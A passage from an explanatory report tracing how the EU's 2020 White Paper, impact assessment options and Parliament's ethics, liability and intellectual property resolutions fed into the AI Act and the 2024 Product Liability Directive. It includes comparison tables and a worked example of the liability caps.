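| Privacy and data governance | Training data; privacy mostly left to the GDPR | Article 10 |
| Transparency | Records and information | Articles 11 to 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Article 10 covers bias; no general duty to consult those affected |
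| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement | No general duty; voluntary codes under Article 95 |
| Accountability | Records and conformity assessment | Articles 12, 17 and 43 |

Societal and environmental well-being is the only one of the Guidelines' seven requirements that never became a general duty for high-risk AI. The White Paper mentions the environment often, but mainly in connection with investment. Consultation with the people affected, which the Guidelines included under fairness, also remained largely voluntary.

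Coeckelbergh and Metzinger complained that the Commission had mostly ignored the expert group's detailed proposals, had not waited for its final results and had let members learn of the White Paper from the press. They called the group's few ethicists a "fig leaf". The table shows that the Commission did use much of the Guidelines. The complaint is stronger when applied to the policy recommendations of June 2019, because the White Paper contained neither the ban on citizen scoring nor the 720 professorships in AI ethics that the group had proposed.

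The two philosophers thought the best idea in the White Paper was a conformity assessment before a high-risk system went on sale. The assessment might include tests of the algorithm and the training data, and systems that kept learning might need repeated checks. If the data did not meet the requirements, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU. The Commission suggested that member states could entrust the assessments to independent bodies, as they already did for many products.

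The Act requires such an assessment but gives independent bodies a smaller role. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The retailer will check its own hiring software, much as it could with ALTAI, but it will have to meet legal requirements and could be fined.

The Commission had expected technical standards to make the requirements more specific, but the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. The bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

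For AI that was not high-risk, the White Paper proposed a voluntary quality label. Joining was optional, but the requirements would bind any company that joined. The Scottish Government worried that consumers might confuse the label with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, and assume that products without the label were less safe. cep noted that a popular label could put pressure on companies to join. The Act contains no such label.

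### From a temporary ban to a partial one

A draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020 discussed a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places. The draft presented the ban as one option and already leaned towards relying on the GDPR instead. The published version omitted the ban.

The European Commission distinguished remote biometric identification from authentication. An automated border gate performs authentication when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. Remote identification compares many people's faces with a database, often without their cooperation. EU data protection law already prohibited the use of biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as substantial public interest. The Commission concluded that remote identification was lawful only where justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. It promised "a broad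 European debate on the specific circumstances, if any" that might justify its use in public places.

The words "if any" left a complete ban possible. In the survey, 28% of respondents supported banning remote biometric identification in public spaces. Respondents could choose from several other answers, including use under conditions, so the remaining 72% did not all approve of the technology.

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission proposed banning police from using real-time identification in public places, with exceptions. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions and extend the ban beyond the police. Member states wanted to keep police access, and the December 2023 agreement restored the exceptions with more safeguards. A court or independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance, and police can rely on the exceptions only in countries whose national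 law permits it.

Parliament did secure other limits. Nobody may build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The police ban doesn't cover a shop that scans customers' faces, but the shop must still comply with the GDPR, and its system would generally be high-risk under the Act.

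### No place for general-purpose models

The White Paper's test for high risk starts from how an AI system is used in a particular sector. This works for a diagnostic tool, but a large language model can summarise a patient's records, write an advertisement or screen CVs, and its developer may not know which of these a customer plans to do. Under the White Paper, a hospital or employer using the model might have had a high-risk application, but the model itself belonged to no category. OpenAI published GPT-3, which could perform many tasks from written instructions, in May 2020, while the consultation was still open.

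The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain a chapter on general-purpose AI models either. The Council and Parliament added it later, according to European Parliament Research. The Council included general-purpose AI in its position in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament added its own rules in June 2023. The rules have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and therefore subject to extra safety duties, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

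The high-risk rules can still apply to a general-purpose system because of how a company sells it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set a demanding standard for developers who want to exclude high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) points out that many developers market their products for recruitment or public sector decisions, and that a sentence in the terms of service forbidding such uses may not be enough.

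## The impact assessment options and Parliament's resolutions, July to October 2020

The White Paper favoured mandatory rules for high-risk AI, but the Commission's procedures required it to compare that option with alternatives, including doing nothing. The Commission listed the alternatives in an inception impact assessment on 23 July 2020. People could comment until 10 September, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). On 20 October, before the Commission had chosen an option, Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, two of them with complete draft laws attached.

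### From no new law to rules for all AI

The Commission compared a baseline with four options, one of which had three versions:

| Option | What the EU would do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Leave its policy unchanged |
| 1 | Encourage industry to regulate itself, without new legislation |
| 2 | Pass a law creating a voluntary label for trustworthy AI |
| 3a | Impose mandatory requirements on one category of AI, notably remote biometric identification |
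| 3b | Impose them on high-risk AI, defined by the White Paper's two-part test or in some other way |
| 3c | Impose them on all AI |
| 4 | Combine these measures according to the level of risk |

The inception impact assessment drew more than 130 comments. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, argued in its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) for requirements on all AI, because organisations often reuse data for purposes unrelated to the original one. One of its examples was the US Secret Service, which had bought location data gathered by phone apps. The Scottish Government had raised a similar worry about repurposed systems. Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, gave a counterexample in its *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020), arguing that software that optimises energy use poses no risk to anyone's rights, so regulating it would only add costs.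 EPIC's point is a good reason to reassess a system when its use changes, but a weak reason to regulate the energy software now.

In the European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Commission Inception Impact Assessment* (2020), European banks asked for guidance on how existing rules applied to AI rather than a new law. If the Commission insisted on legislation, they could accept rules for high-risk AI, provided these covered only serious harm, such as danger to life. They thought existing regulation already protected their customers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the full study that accompanied the proposed Act, identified a gap in that protection because no sector-specific EU rules covered unregulated lenders that assessed consumers' creditworthiness.

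EPIC and the banks both disliked the voluntary label. EPIC feared that companies would use it to justify higher prices, and pointed out that people cannot choose a different system when the police or an employer uses AI on them. The banks, like cep, thought that companies would have little real choice about joining.

ALLAI's *Next phase of the European AI regulation process* proposed soft law and voluntary labelling for low-impact systems, mandatory requirements for medium- and high-impact ones, and special limits on a few exceptionally intrusive uses. Apart from the labelling, this is close to the structure of the Act.

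EPIC also wanted EU rules to be a minimum that member states could exceed. The Act mostly prevents this, although member states may pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification and on the use of AI by employers.

### What the Commission chose

By April 2021 the Commission had revised its list of options. Industry self-regulation was now part of the baseline, and a law only on biometric identification was no longer a separate option. The Commission had added an option to regulate AI sector by sector, with one set of rules for recruitment software, for example, and another for medical devices. It was concerned that each law might define AI differently, that two laws might impose inconsistent duties on the same system, and that amending so many laws could take a very long time.

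The Commission chose Option 3+, a single law with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in any sector and voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.

The new list also included bans, which none of the July options had mentioned by name. The European Commission now wanted "clear red lines when AI cannot be used", bringing back the term "red lines", which had disappeared from the expert group's draft in 2018. It proposed to prohibit social scoring by public authorities and AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits vulnerable groups in ways likely to harm them. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked for red lines, including bans on predictive policing and on AI in migration control. The Commission considered these two bans but rejected them because it expected its new requirements to deal with the risks.

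At a special meeting on 1 and 2 October 2020, the European Council, made up mainly of the member states' heads of state or government, called for a clear determination of what counted as high-risk AI. cep had already complained that the White Paper did not determine this clearly. The Commission responded by listing high-risk uses in the proposed Act, but the list did not settle every case, and in 2026 the Commission was still drafting guidelines on how to apply it.

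### What Parliament can request

Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament needs the votes of a majority of all its members to formally ask the Commission to propose a law. In October 2020 that meant 353 of 705. The Commission can refuse but has to give reasons. It can also accept the request and propose a very different law, because a draft attached to a resolution does not bind it.

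Von der Leyen had promised in 2019 to answer Parliament's requests under Article 225 with legislation. This made it politically awkward for the Commission to refuse, but the Commission still decided what a proposal would contain. Parliament had also used Article 225 in February 2017 to request civil law rules on robotics, and the Commission did not propose a law on liability for AI until more than five years later.

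The ethics and liability resolutions of October 2020 were formal requests under Article 225, but the resolution on intellectual property was not and had no draft law attached.

### The ethics resolution

Parliament adopted the ethics resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco was responsible for drafting it as rapporteur. In the text put to the vote, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the legal affairs committee called the expert group's principles a good starting point but said they could not ensure that developers and deployers acted fairly. The committee considered ethical principles effective only if the law contained them and named those responsible for checking compliance.

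The attached draft regulation applied broad principles to all AI and detailed duties to high-risk AI. Like the White Paper, it used both sector and use to identify high-risk AI. The risky sectors included employment, education, healthcare, finance and defence. High-risk systems had to remain under human oversight, and people had to be able to regain full control of them, by shutting them down if necessary. Other duties concerned safety, transparency, bias, privacy, the environment, social responsibility and gender equality. Anyone harmed by a system had a right to redress.

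| Subject | Parliament's draft of 2020 | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, student assessment and loans | High-risk | High-risk, but for loans only the credit scoring of individuals |
| Elections | High-risk | High-risk if the system is meant to influence votes |
| Autonomous military systems | High-risk | Outside the Act |
| Compliance check for high-risk AI | National supervisory authority | Usually the developer, for listed uses |
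| Proof of compliance | European certificate of ethical compliance | The developer's declaration and the CE mark |
| Environment and gender equality | Duties for high-risk AI | Mainly voluntary codes |
| Remote biometric identification in public places | Public authorities only, under strict conditions | Partial ban on real-time police use; most other uses high-risk |

The certificate was the most ambitious part of the draft. A national authority would have assessed the retailer's CV-ranking software and certified it if it met the requirements. Developers of AI that was not high-risk could have applied for a certificate voluntarily. The Act requires every member state to appoint supervisors, as Parliament wanted, but for most listed uses they inspect systems already on sale or in use.

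Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than Parliament's version, which would have required authorities to have enough specialists to test everything from exam software to traffic control. But an authority that inspects only some systems after sale may not find a discriminatory hiring tool until the tool has rejected many people.

The European Commission said it had left out some of the duties Parliament had proposed, on environmental well-being, social responsibility and gender equality, because they were too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into practice. This reasoning is more convincing for social responsibility than for the environment, since a developer can measure or estimate how much electricity a system uses. The AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption.

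The Commission left out the right to redress because existing laws such as the GDPR already covered part of it, and a separate law on AI liability, planned for late 2021 or early 2022, was supposed to cover the rest. In later negotiations Parliament obtained a right to complain to the authorities and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation, but neither provides compensation.

### The liability resolution

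Parliament's other formal request, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), dealt with compensation and passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. Members argued that existing liability law generally worked well but could fail the victims of opaque systems. Someone hit by a delivery robot, for example, may have no contract with the company that runs it and no way of showing what that company did wrong.

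The draft regulation concerned operators, while claims against manufacturers would mostly remain under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. A "frontend" operator controls a risk connected with the system and benefits from its use, much like a car owner. A "backend" operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. If a system had several operators, a victim could claim full compensation from any of them, and the operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

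Operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable, even if they proved that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Their only defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control. They would also have to carry insurance, under rules modelled on EU law for motor vehicles.

For all other AI, liability would depend on fault, but the law would presume the operator was at fault. To rebut this, an operator could show that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed every available update. It could also show that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions. If a hacker caused the damage and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have to pay.

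#### How the compensation caps worked

Strict liability had low limits. Operators would pay no more than €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If one operation of a system harmed several people, the victims would share these amounts.

Suppose a company's autonomous drone, of a type on the high-risk list, crashes and starts a fire. It destroys property worth €900,000 belonging to one neighbour and €600,000 belonging to another. Each loss is below the €1 million cap, but together they come to €1.5 million. Article 5(2) of the draft reduces both claims in the same proportion, here to two thirds:

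| Victim | Loss | Payment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | €900,000 | €600,000 | €300,000 |
| Second neighbour | €600,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Total | €1,500,000 | €1,000,000 | €500,000 |

The neighbours could still have sued the manufacturer for the rest if the drone was defective. Parliament wanted to encourage member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases where damage far exceeded the caps.

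Parliament justified the low caps by noting that they applied to a single operation of one system, whereas product liability can involve the same defect across a whole product line. It also worried that high premiums would discourage research and innovation. But €2 million is very little for an accident that kills or injures ten people. EU law at the time required motor insurance to cover about €6 million per accident or €1.2 million per victim for personal injury.

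The draft was also inconsistent about injuries. Article 5 set the limit for harm to health at €2 million, but Article 6 applied the €1 million limit to compensation for non-fatal injuries.

#### Two meanings of high-risk

Parliament used two definitions of high-risk AI on the same day. The liability draft classed an autonomous system as high-risk if it had significant potential to harm people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Members contrasted people in a public square, who do not know they are exposed to a system, with hospital patients who have agreed to surgery.

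The retailer's hiring software was therefore high-risk under the ethics draft. It was probably not high-risk under the liability draft, because it affects identifiable people who have applied for a job. There were reasons for using different tests, since the ethics law was meant to prevent harm and the liability law to decide who paid for it. But a company would have had to check two lists, and Parliament left the list in the liability draft blank.

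#### From electronic persons to human operators

In its 2017 robotics resolution, Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018.

By 2020 the European Parliament had concluded that AI did not need legal personality. It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision, the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

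This was the more practical approach. A robot has no money of its own, so a person or company would have to fund its compensation payments anyway, and making the robot liable could protect its owner from claims. Parliament kept compulsory insurance, another idea from 2017, but rejected an EU compensation fund financed with public money.

### What became of AI liability

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance. Victims generally still had to prove that someone was at fault. If they proved this and met certain other conditions, a court could presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Courts could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Parliament's draft would have helped victims more because it presumed the fault itself.

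In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this weaker proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who was also Parliament's rapporteur for the directive, opposed the withdrawal. As a result, the separate liability law that the Commission had cited in 2021 when it left redress out of the Act was never adopted.

Parliament had more success with product liability. In its 2020 resolution, it had also asked the Commission to revise the 1985 directive, clarify whether it covered digital products and consider easing the burden of proof. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, does much of this. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes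 either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones.

If the drone was a new model with defective software, the two neighbours could claim their full losses on private property from its manufacturer, because the directive sets no cap. A claim against the company that flew it would depend on national law, which in some countries already makes aircraft operators strictly liable. An applicant whom the hiring software rejected unfairly would have to rely on equality law, the GDPR or national liability law, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

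### AI-generated works

The intellectual property resolution, drafted by the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné, distinguished between works people make using AI as a tool and works AI produces by itself. Parliament thought the latter might not qualify for copyright, because originality is linked to a human author. It also opposed giving AI legal personality for this purpose. The Act does not change the rules on authorship, so courts still apply the older test of whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation. In 2023 a Prague court refused to protect an image made with DALL-E, partly because the claimant had not proved that he was its author. The Act's copyright provisions mainly concern the material used to train AI. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for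 rights holders who opt out of text and data mining.
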